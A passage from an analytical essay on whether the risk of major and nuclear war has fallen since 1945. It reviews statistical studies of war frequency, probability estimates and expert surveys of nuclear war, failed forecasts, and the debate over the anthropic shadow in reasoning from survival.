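The finished study, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), is stronger. It modelled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the big ones, and found that 1950 was the most likely change-point. Hjort told Science Norway that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between before and after was clear. Mathematicians at the University of York allowed for several changes in a broader set of wars. They found that the bloodshed of 1910 to 1950 had a distinct beginning and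 end, and found another shift towards peace in the early 1990s.

Spagat and colleagues changed the data as well as the method. They used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths. The sides need not be recognised states. Before 1951, these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 more would have begun by 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few at the earlier rate is below 1 in 10,000.

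This is strong evidence that new wars became less frequent, but much of the decline may have been in colonial conquest. The nineteenth century had the most new wars, and by 1950 little was left to conquer. Compared with 1900–1950 alone, the later slowdown is only suggestive, because chance would produce it about 7 percent of the time. Spagat and colleagues also found no good evidence of a decline in the largest quarter of wars when they counted deaths without adjusting for population.

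These studies disagree less than they appear to. Nygård and colleagues find a change partly because they include small wars, and there are enough of those to detect one. Spagat and colleagues add the many wars outside Europe that the older list omits. Clauset, Braumoeller, and Cirillo and Taleb concentrate on the largest wars, of which there have been very few. There is good evidence of a decline in ordinary wars, but poor evidence of a decline in wars that could bring down civilisation.

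### No proof of a change, or proof of no change?

A test may find no decline in war either because there was none or because the test was too weak to detect it. Spagat and colleagues found that if wars above the median size had become 30 percent rarer after 1950, their own test would have missed the change more than half the time. For larger wars, the test is even more likely to miss a real decline.

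Sceptics of a decline in major war have sometimes claimed more than the data support. In 2015 Cirillo and Taleb wrote that the data were "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. In their chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they make the much stronger claim that the risk of violent conflict "has not been decreasing". Clauset allows that a change may have happened but thinks it cannot have been dramatic. That may be true of wars with 26,625 deaths, but it doesn't follow for a war as large as the Second World War. His model puts the probability of such a war at 43 percent per century, which implies a chance of about 63 percent of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. If the risk had fallen to zero in 1945, the chance would be 100 percent, so the record since then barely distinguishes an unchanged risk from no risk at all.

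The evidence slightly favours the more hopeful hypothesis, that the risk of major war fell to zero, over the hypothesis that it stayed the same. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now put 61 percent on the hopeful one. Stijn van Weezel, who allowed for many possibilities between these extremes in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), put the probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947 at 66 percent or more. These figures give modest reason for hope, but far less confidence than the argument from survival needs.

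### The record since 2003

The data in most of these tests end between 2003 and 2011, and the world has since become more violent. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, up from 61 in 2024 (*UCDP* 2025) and the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. These included conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

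Uppsala counts a conflict once 25 people have died in battle in a year. Of the record 65 conflicts, only 13 passed 1,000 battle deaths, which is the most since 1992 but not a record. No two of the strongest powers have fought each other directly, so Gaddis's original observation still holds.

The war in Ukraine is well above Clauset's threshold for a large war. If large wars had continued at their average rate since 1823, we would expect about three between 2004 and 2025. At the slower rate of the long peace, we would expect one or two. One such war fits either rate, and even two or three would not be enough to tell which rate is right.

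Recent papers have revisited the question without including these newer wars. *Pi-Change* (2026) tests a new method for finding change-points on data about wars from 1816 to 2007, and finds two main breaks, around the two world wars. But the method lets researchers specify in advance where they expect a break, and here they had specified 1914 and 1939. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often certain words appear in print, an idea Pinker suggested, to the Norwegian result. This could narrow down the date only if language and war changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

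### Why the causes are hard to separate

Even if the risk of major war fell around 1950, researchers could not measure how much each possible cause contributed, because there are too few great powers to compare. By then the United Nations was five years old, governments were cutting tariffs, West Germany and Japan had become democracies or were on the way, NATO had just formed, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, and millions of people remembered the last war. Separating these causes would require great powers that had some of them and lacked the others, but France and Germany, for example, have had nearly all of them at once.

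An exact date for the change might help explain it, but the plausible range runs from 1945 to the mid-1970s. Spagat and colleagues favour the Korean War as the turning point. In 1950 North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then the American-led forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts ended in disaster, and the great powers learned to keep their wars limited. This explanation fits a change in 1950, but so does the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949.

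Studying pairs of countries gives researchers many more cases, though few of the pairs ever go to war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeats an earlier study of how trade and alliances affect military disputes, but uses wars as the outcome, and finds no effect. Because wars are so rare, this is also weak evidence that trade and alliances don't affect war.

Individual cases can rule out some simple explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and only one was a democracy, so neither trade nor shared democracy can explain why they stayed at peace. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious candidate, but it can't explain every long peace between great powers. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, points out that the three longest in modern history all came after 1815, and two of them before nuclear weapons existed. He takes this as a sign that war has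 been declining for two centuries. The longer of those two lasted from 1871 to 1914.

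## Estimates and forecasts of the chance of nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, nearly twice as long as the European peace that ended in 1914. That record limits how dangerous the nuclear age can have been, but only loosely. Engineers and forecasters have tried to narrow the range of plausible risk by modelling how a war might start and by surveying experts.

### Counting peaceful years

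Laplace's rule, which gave about 1.1 percent a year for a list of 13 near misses, also works if each year counts as one trial. After 81 years without nuclear war, the chance of one in the next year is:

1 / (81 + 2) = 1 in 83, or about 1.2 percent

The same rule gives about even odds of getting through another 81 years without a nuclear war. These estimates depend partly on the uniform prior. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 100 percent, lowers the estimated chance of nuclear war in the next year from 1.2 percent to 0.6 percent.

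We can also ask which risks the record rules out. If the chance of war is *p* every year, the chance of 81 peaceful years in a row is:

(1 − *p*)^81

This drops below 5 percent once *p* is above about 3.6 percent. By the usual statistical convention, we can reject any constant yearly risk higher than that.

Lower risks are much harder to tell apart. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war was 92 percent if the yearly risk was 0.1 percent, 44 percent if it was 1 percent, and about 19 percent if it was 2 percent. The record therefore favours a risk of 0.1 percent over a risk of 1 percent by only about two to one, so someone who began with even odds between them should now put 68 percent on the lower one. Over an 80-year life, though, the lower risk adds up to an 8 percent chance of seeing a nuclear war, and the higher one adds up to 55 percent.

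The risk plainly varies from year to year, though all of the above assumes it is constant. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. When the risk varies, our record of survival limits only the total risk over the whole period. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of war in 1962 and none in any other year. The odds of surviving all 81 years would be the same as with a steady annual risk of 0.85 percent, but the risk next year would be very different. Hellman still uses a constant risk for the future, because nobody knows when the next crisis will come.

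### Models that break a war into steps

When a disaster has never happened, engineers study the steps that could lead to it. Hellman's example is Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000 and would have seemed the safest airliner in the world to anyone who counted only crashes. But its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of slower airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that July, debris from a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire.

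Hellman published a similar analysis of nuclear deterrence in 2008, and Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, sets it out for students. He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. In 50 years he found three events that could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threats to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to one. He then judged that a crisis of that kind had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon:

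3/50 × 1/3 × (10 to 50 percent) = 0.2 to 1 percent a year

Allowing a further 10 to 50 percent chance that first use would grow into full-scale war, he got 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

The first two numbers come from history, but their threes cancel when multiplied, so the estimate's only historical input is one crisis in 50 years. The rest is Hellman's judgement of how dangerous that crisis was. He notes that the result is too low because it leaves out every other cause of war.

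His more recent estimate, about 1 percent a year for a major nuclear war, comes from ruling out higher and lower figures. He thinks 10 percent is too high because deterrence has lasted since 1955. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low because it implies that deterrence could last roughly a thousand years, through about 15 crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis, when at least one of them would probably go wrong. This again depends on how likely each crisis is to end in nuclear war. If the chance is 1 percent, there is an 86 percent chance that all 15 would end peacefully.

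Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a more detailed model of one kind of war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches its missiles. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back to its possible causes. Where several things must all happen, the model multiplies their chances. Where any one of several paths is enough, it adds their yearly rates. A simplified version looks like this:

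```
Mistaken launch by the United States or Russia
|
|-- EITHER in calm times, when ALL of these happen:
|     - a serious false alarm       DATA: 0 or 2 a year (US, 1977-83)
|     - officers take it to
|       the country's leader        JUDGEMENT: no known US case
|     - the leader orders a launch  JUDGEMENT: never happened
|
|-- OR in a US-Russian crisis, when ALL of these happen:
      - a crisis is under way       JUDGEMENT: most likely 2% a year
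      - nobody explains a false
        alarm in time               PART DATA: 43 to 255 alarms a year
      - the leader orders a launch  JUDGEMENT: never happened
```

(The full tree also includes a terrorist bomb that one country mistakes for the other's attack. In the model this matters far less than ordinary false alarms.)

The last step in each branch is the hardest to estimate. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which false signs of attack had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear launch. In 1995, Russian warning officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues use the same uniform prior that Laplace used. With one case and no launch, that prior gives a 1 in 3 chance that the next leader in that position would launch. They acknowledge that the weakness of their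 method may be most obvious here.

They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. The median result was 0.9 percent a year, and the middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent. They also checked the model against the 37 years since 1975, when the warning systems they describe came into use. That record is evidence against an average estimate above 8 percent a year. Their model is consistent with the record, but almost any other model would be too.

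Some of the model's behaviour comes from its statistics. For example, reducing the number of false alarms lowers the estimated risk less than one would expect, because it leaves less evidence that officers can recognise a false alarm.

The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, their leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Both figures depend on the same doubtful inputs, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

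In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war. They describe 14. In some, a state decides to strike first, and in the others it strikes in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating. They also list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. But they decline to give a probability, because historians disagree about how close each incident came to nuclear war and any figure would require "considerable guesswork". Two of the three had worked on the earlier fault tree, which did give a probability. Governments do not seem to have a better method. RAND, an American research organisation, found no method that the United States consistently uses to assess the risk of war by mistake.

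The research group Rethink Priorities combined several kinds of estimate and got 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. The many results near 1 percent are not independent, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, who relied on what Kennedy and his advisers had said about the odds in 1962. The years without nuclear war also rule out a much higher risk, whatever the method, but no comparable evidence rules out a risk of 0.1 percent.

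### Surveys of experts

Researchers have also surveyed people who study the subject. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. A typical participant spent nine hours on the survey. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 percent.

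The table compares these answers with those of earlier surveys. The 2015 figure comes from Project for Study of the 21st Century's *PS21 survey experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015) and seems to be an average. The other figures are medians.

| Year | Panel | Event | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
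| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 20 years | 6.8% | 0.35% |
| 2022 | 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
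| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |

The yearly rates broadly fall as the event gets worse, as they should. But the two groups of superforecasters gave almost the same rate for very different events. One event was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 80 times as many deaths as the 2024 question required. Either the second group was much more optimistic, or people cannot reliably tell one very small probability from another.

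Medians also hide wide disagreement. Answers to the 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 of the 79 experts chose the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. Scouras (2019) points out in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that the true probability can lie in only one range, so most of the experts must have been wrong. The survey did not record their assumptions or reasons, so it is hard to learn anything from the disagreement.

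Superforecasters have a proven record, but mostly on questions that are answered within a year or two. Nobody has a record of correctly judging risks of one in a thousand, because that would take centuries to establish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes a partial remedy from the 2022 tournament, in which forecasters also predicted whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 or 2030. These questions are answered sooner, but a few years without such an event can discredit only forecasters who thought it very likely.

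The answers about causes may be more useful than the headline figures. In the 2024 survey, participants typically thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 percent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Experts also thought that six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. One was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, which they gave a 15 percent chance of being built. Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a notice for a Harvard seminar on a later article about the survey, gives the same 5 and 1 percent medians. It adds that participants thought less of two widely discussed ideas, a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the American president's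 sole authority to launch them.

### Predictions that have come due

Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of war during the Cuban crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at no more than 1 in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, remembered wondering whether he would live to see another Saturday.

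The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence about whether Kennedy or Bundy better estimated the risk of war. Peace had a 50 to 67 percent chance by Kennedy's estimate and at least a 99 percent chance by Bundy's, so the outcome favours Bundy's estimate by at most two to one. Similarly, survival is compatible with a forecast of a 30 percent chance of nuclear war, which implies a 70 percent chance of avoiding it.

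Archival evidence has since proved more informative about the danger of the Cuban missile crisis than its peaceful outcome. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and none of them knew that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against a landing. McNamara later said that the troops would almost surely have used them against an invasion force. At the height of the crisis, Moscow forbade its commander in Cuba to use any nuclear weapons without its approval. That order is somewhat reassuring, but Soviet officers there also shot down an American U-2 without the permission they needed. This evidence suggests that Bundy's estimate was too low, at least for the case in which Kennedy had taken his generals' advice.

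Other predictions failed more clearly. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of them happened. Russell had left out the possibility that rival states would keep their weapons for decades without using them. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. About a month later, a single switch prevented a hydrogen bomb from exploding at Goldsboro. Snow was closer to being right than his critics usually allow, but the explosions he called certain did not happen.

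Some more recent predictions of nuclear terrorism can also now be checked. Scouras lists several from the years after the attacks of September 2001. The physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. The Harvard scholar Graham Allison and the former defence secretary William Perry each gave even odds of a terrorist nuclear attack within ten years. David Albright, who tracks nuclear programmes, said less than 1 percent. There has been no attack. The chance of ten years without one was 11 percent on Garwin's estimate, 50 percent on Allison's and Perry's, and over 99 percent on Albright's. The first decade therefore favoured Albright over Garwin by about nine to one, but over Allison and Perry by only two to one. If Garwin's 20 percent applied every year, the chance of no attack by now would be under 2 percent.

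*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With one bullet in six chambers, playing every year means a risk of about 17 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of four years without nuclear war is 48 percent, so the absence of nuclear war since then is only weak evidence that Hellman was wrong.

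### What a failed warning shows

A warning can also fail to come true because people act on it. The best example is Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear powers, which he said would happen if governments did nothing to stop it. They did a good deal. Snow's certainty also depended on there being no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race speeding up and several more countries joining it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, and fewer countries built the bomb than he expected, but the arms race went on.

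Not all forecasters can use this excuse. Russell thought only a world government could prevent disaster, but the world avoided disaster without one. Morgenthau thought nothing could prevent a third world war, so he can't claim that his warning helped prevent it. Forecasters who use the excuse need to show that people took the measures they had called for, or similar ones, and that those measures plausibly reduced the danger.

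A long run of forecasts can be refuted even when no single forecast is. Suppose a method had given a 30 percent chance of nuclear war at the start of each of the past eight decades. If the method was sound, the chance of eight peaceful decades was 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. If the true chance of war was 3 percent a decade, so that the forecasts were ten times too high, the chance of eight peaceful decades was 78 percent. The peaceful record would then be almost 14 times as likely if the forecasts were exaggerated as if they were sound, though any one peaceful decade would be only 1.4 times as likely.

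Each decade is one trial of these forecasts, however many people made them. If a hundred writers predict a nuclear war in the 1980s and it doesn't happen, they have all failed the same test. Lists of failed predictions tend to count them as a hundred separate failures, which makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Repeated overestimates should lower our trust in the reasoning behind them. Russell and Snow both argued, roughly, that with enough weapons and enough time something was bound to go wrong. That may be true over a long enough period, but it gave them no way to tell whether it would take ten years or a thousand, and both chose dates that were too early. *Notes on ‘Atomic Obsession’ (2009)*, an essay written to find lessons for governing AI, agrees with Mueller that nuclear weapons have mattered less than most people in the 1940s expected.

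Forecasts of nuclear war still imply some risk even if we trust them less. Dividing a forecast of 30 percent per decade by ten gives 3 percent per decade, or about 0.3 percent per year, which is close to what experts in 2024 expected for a war that kills at least 10 million people.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives a different reason to discount the record of false alarms. If a prediction of the end of the world had come true, nobody would be here to count it. That could apply to the first of Russell's three possibilities. It does not apply to Snow's prediction, because if a few bombs had gone off in the 1960s, many people would have survived to say he was right.

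## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating those who survived a danger as typical of everyone who faced it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David finds ten centenarians who eat that way and learns that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing, because anyone the diet killed at 60 could not be in his sample, so he would have found the same thing even if the diet were harmful.

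Suppose instead that David had picked ten people at random in their youth, and all ten had lived to 100. Their survival would be good evidence for the diet. Both groups consist entirely of survivors, so the bias comes from how David chose them.

Everyone who looks back on the nuclear age lives in a civilisation that survived it. Some philosophers think this makes us like someone trying to estimate life expectancy after meeting only centenarians. If they are right, our survival is weak evidence of how dangerous the past was, and step 3 of the argument from survival does not follow from step 2.

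### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the best-known version of this idea in *Anthropic Shadow*. They argued that estimates of how often very deadly catastrophes happen will be too low if they are based on the historical record. Their example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. On one speculative hypothesis, the Toba eruption left only about 1,000 people alive.

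Suppose that such an eruption has a probability *P* of happening in a given period, and that humans have a probability *Q* of surviving it. There are two ways for us to be here afterwards:

- The eruption did not happen. The probability of this is 1 − *P*.
- The eruption happened and humans survived it. The probability of this is *P* × *Q*.

The total probability that we exist is the sum of the two. The probability that the eruption happened, given that we exist, is the second divided by that sum:

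*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković and colleagues set *P*, the probability of an eruption, at 0.5 and *Q*, the probability that people survive one, at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would then have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with people, only 50, or about 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

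The gap grows as the eruption becomes deadlier. This table keeps *P* at 0.5:

| Chance of surviving an eruption (*Q*) | Share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past | True risk divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0 | No limit |

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, every planet that still has observers will have no record of one, whether the risk was 1 percent or 99 percent. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, an earlier paper with the same model, Ćirković (2007) wrote that we can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because it would have prevented us from existing today.

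### Estimating a risk nobody knows

The formula is correct, but it predicts what survivors will find in their past from a known risk. Someone studying the past has to infer an unknown risk from what they find. Thomas argues that when people who worry about the anthropic shadow make this inference, they leave out the fact that they survived, which is important evidence.

He imagines an earthling called Jack who is trying to estimate the risk of eruptions. Suppose, for example, that each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and that Jack finds traces of exactly one eruption in the past 11 periods. Jack wants to know whether the risk of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period or 1 in 11.

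| Evidence | Probability if the risk is 1 in 2 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower risk, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | The higher risk, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower risk, by about 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among planets that survive, even a very high risk leaves few eruptions in the record, so we would expect to find one eruption in 11 periods if the true risk were 5.5 times as high. But a planet with such a high risk would hardly ever survive for 11 periods. Anyone who uses the middle row and ignores the top one will greatly overestimate the danger.

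The two effects cancel exactly. If eruptions were harmless, someone who found one eruption in 11 periods would also favour the lower risk by 72 to 1. Once Jack knows there was one eruption, the chance that life survived it is 1 in 10 under either hypothesis, so survival gives him no reason to adjust the count. He can ignore how deadly eruptions are and estimate the risk from how often they happened.

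*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) had reached the same result by imagining a planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will have had fewer catastrophes than average, which is a reason to estimate a higher risk than their count of catastrophes suggests. But a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare, which is a reason to estimate a lower risk. These two effects cancel, so they can estimate the risk by simply counting catastrophes.

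Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that existence is different from the colour of the sky, because nobody can observe their own non-existence. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars. Her life never depended on the Earth's volcanoes, so she can treat the Earth's survival as evidence that they are not very dangerous. If she and Jack share all their geological data, they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's opinion of volcanoes.

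The argument also covers events that nobody could survive. If eruptions were like that, Jack would be certain to find none in his past, but he would still learn something from the fact that he exists. Thomas compares this to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Zero is probably too low an estimate of the chance of heads, but the chance must be small.

If Thomas is right, a long history of survival can be strong evidence. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas recounts that in 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the yearly chance of natural extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is about 1 in 14,000. They worried that the anthropic shadow might undermine this result, but Thomas thinks it doesn't. Still, the result is reassuring only about dangers that were present for all that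 time.

### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie proposed a test of the idea that survivors should not be surprised to be alive. Fifty expert marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner, and they all miss. Even if each marksman misses one shot in ten, the chance that all fifty miss by accident is 1 in 10^50. Although the prisoner wouldn't be there to think about it if they hadn't missed, he should conclude that they almost certainly meant to miss, even if he had thought such a plot very unlikely.

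Crisford makes a similar point with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one without knowing which it is, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If you could learn nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to switch gives you about a 0.1 percent chance, because you would have to use the dangerous gun once.

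In the comments, the statistician Jonas Moss defended the shadow. He argued that people have to take their existence as given, since they will never observe a world where they don't exist. The example of the two guns changed his mind. He realized that he was treating survival as certain when he estimated the risk but not when he decided what to do, and he called that incoherent. He still felt uneasy about pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

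The same dispute comes up in cosmology. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) identifies the issue as whether to treat the existence of life as evidence or assume it from the start, and its argument for many histories depends on rejecting the second view. The firing squad example is a good reason to reject that view, at least when there is only one prisoner. If a million prisoners faced squads that always shot to kill, and one survived by a fluke, that survivor would have less reason to suspect a plot.

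### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The universe may contain many inhabited planets, so we need some rule for reasoning about which observer we happen to be. Philosophers mostly discuss two:

- **The self-sampling assumption.** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist.
- **The self-indication assumption.** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. This makes a world with more observers more likely, because it gives you more chances to be in it.

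The economist Philip Trammell applies both to a simple example in an online discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose (2024) started. The world is either dangerous or safe, with even odds. A dangerous world has a 50 percent chance of ending after one period, and a safe world never does. Any world that survives lasts for two periods, with one person alive in each. There are three possible histories:

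| History | Probability | People who ever live |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, ends after one period | 25% | 1 |
| Dangerous, survives | 25% | 2 |
| Safe | 50% | 2 |

You find yourself in the second period. What is the chance that your world is dangerous?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you multiply the probability of each history by the chance that a random person in it lives in the second period. That gives 25% × 1/2 for the dangerous world that survives and 50% × 1/2 for the safe one, so the chance that your world is dangerous is 1 in 3.

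Under the self-indication assumption, you compare the possible people in the second period directly. One is in a history with a probability of 25 percent and the other is in a history with a probability of 50 percent, so the answer is again 1 in 3.

So both rules lower the chance of danger from 50 to 33 percent, exactly as if you had seen a day without rain and were wondering how wet the climate was. (They disagree in the first period. Self-sampling gives a 60 percent chance of danger there, because a random person in a short history is certain to live at its start. This is a small version of the "doomsday argument", which holds that humanity probably has a short future because we would otherwise be unusually early.)

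Self-indication and self-sampling give different answers when there are many planets. Suppose there are 1,000, either all dangerous or all safe. About 500 people will live in the second period if the planets are dangerous, and 1,000 if they are safe. Self-indication still gives a 1 in 3 chance of danger. Self-sampling gives 40 percent, because a third of all the people on dangerous planets live in the second period, compared with half of those on safe planets. That is still lower than the 57 percent it gives in the first period, so survival remains evidence of safety.

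The full anthropic shadow appears only if you also shrink the pool you imagine being picked from. If the pool contains only people in the second period, everyone in it has survived, whether the planets are dangerous or safe. As with David's centenarians, your survival is then no evidence of whether the planets are dangerous, and the chance that they are stays at 50 percent.

Crisford thinks this pool is arbitrary. Outside a toy model, it isn't clear whether the pool should contain observers who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began on it, or 100,000 years after the start of language. He also points out that Bostrom, a proponent of the shadow, has argued elsewhere that such an argument is not rigorous if its conclusion depends heavily on the choice of pool. Trammell doubts that anyone has defended the pool the shadow needs, and *Anthropic Shadow*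 does not discuss the choice. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, adds that the two rules agree again if each planet has its own independent chance of being dangerous, so that most universes contain both dangerous and safe planets.

The critics have the stronger argument. An anthropic shadow is possible, but only if the universe has many planets that share the same unknown level of risk, and if we reason from a pool of observers that few people would choose for any other purpose.

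### Evidence from other planets

It is safest to use evidence that a selection effect could not have distorted. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for such evidence about disasters that could destroy whole planets. Some physicists had wondered whether particle accelerators might set one off. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. The anthropic shadow is supposed to undermine this kind of inference.

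Other planets provide evidence about some of these disasters. If collisions sometimes turned planets into black holes, that might have happened to Mars or Neptune without affecting us, and it has not. Vacuum decay, in which empty space would collapse into a different state, would leave no such evidence. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so it would reach us at the same moment as the light showing that it had destroyed another planet.

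Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were common, planets that formed late would usually be destroyed before anyone could evolve on them, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this with estimates of when habitable planets formed and calculated, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so the yearly risk from accelerators is at most about 1 in a trillion.

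Thomas thinks their method is more complicated than it needs to be. At 95 percent confidence, it gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between disasters, while simply counting the time since the Big Bang gives 4.5 billion. Their method is still useful because it should persuade people on both sides of the dispute.

Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not apply to disasters that people cause with new technology, such as nuclear annihilation. We have no other planets with nuclear-armed states to compare with ours. But some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's survival. For example, an engineer can run thousands of laboratory tests on the kind of switch that held at Goldsboro and count how often it fails.

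### Nuclear war would have left survivors

The anthropic shadow hides only events that leave nobody to observe them, and a nuclear war would probably have left many people. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a selection effect still applies, because a nuclear war would have lowered the world's population and so made a random observer less likely to live in a world that has had one.

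That effect is real under some rules, but small. Suppose that a nuclear war would have killed half of humanity, though nobody knows the true figure and it would depend heavily on the war. One hypothesis is that nuclear war by now was 99 percent likely, and another is that it was almost impossible. If we ignore selection, peace favours the safer hypothesis by 100 to 1. Now suppose we make every assumption that would strengthen the shadow, so that there are 1,000 planets like ours and we count only people at our stage of history. Under the dangerous hypothesis, 10 planets are at peace with full populations, and 990 have had a war and have half as many people each. About 2 percent of the people counted live in peace, so peace still favours the safer hypothesis by about 50 to 1.

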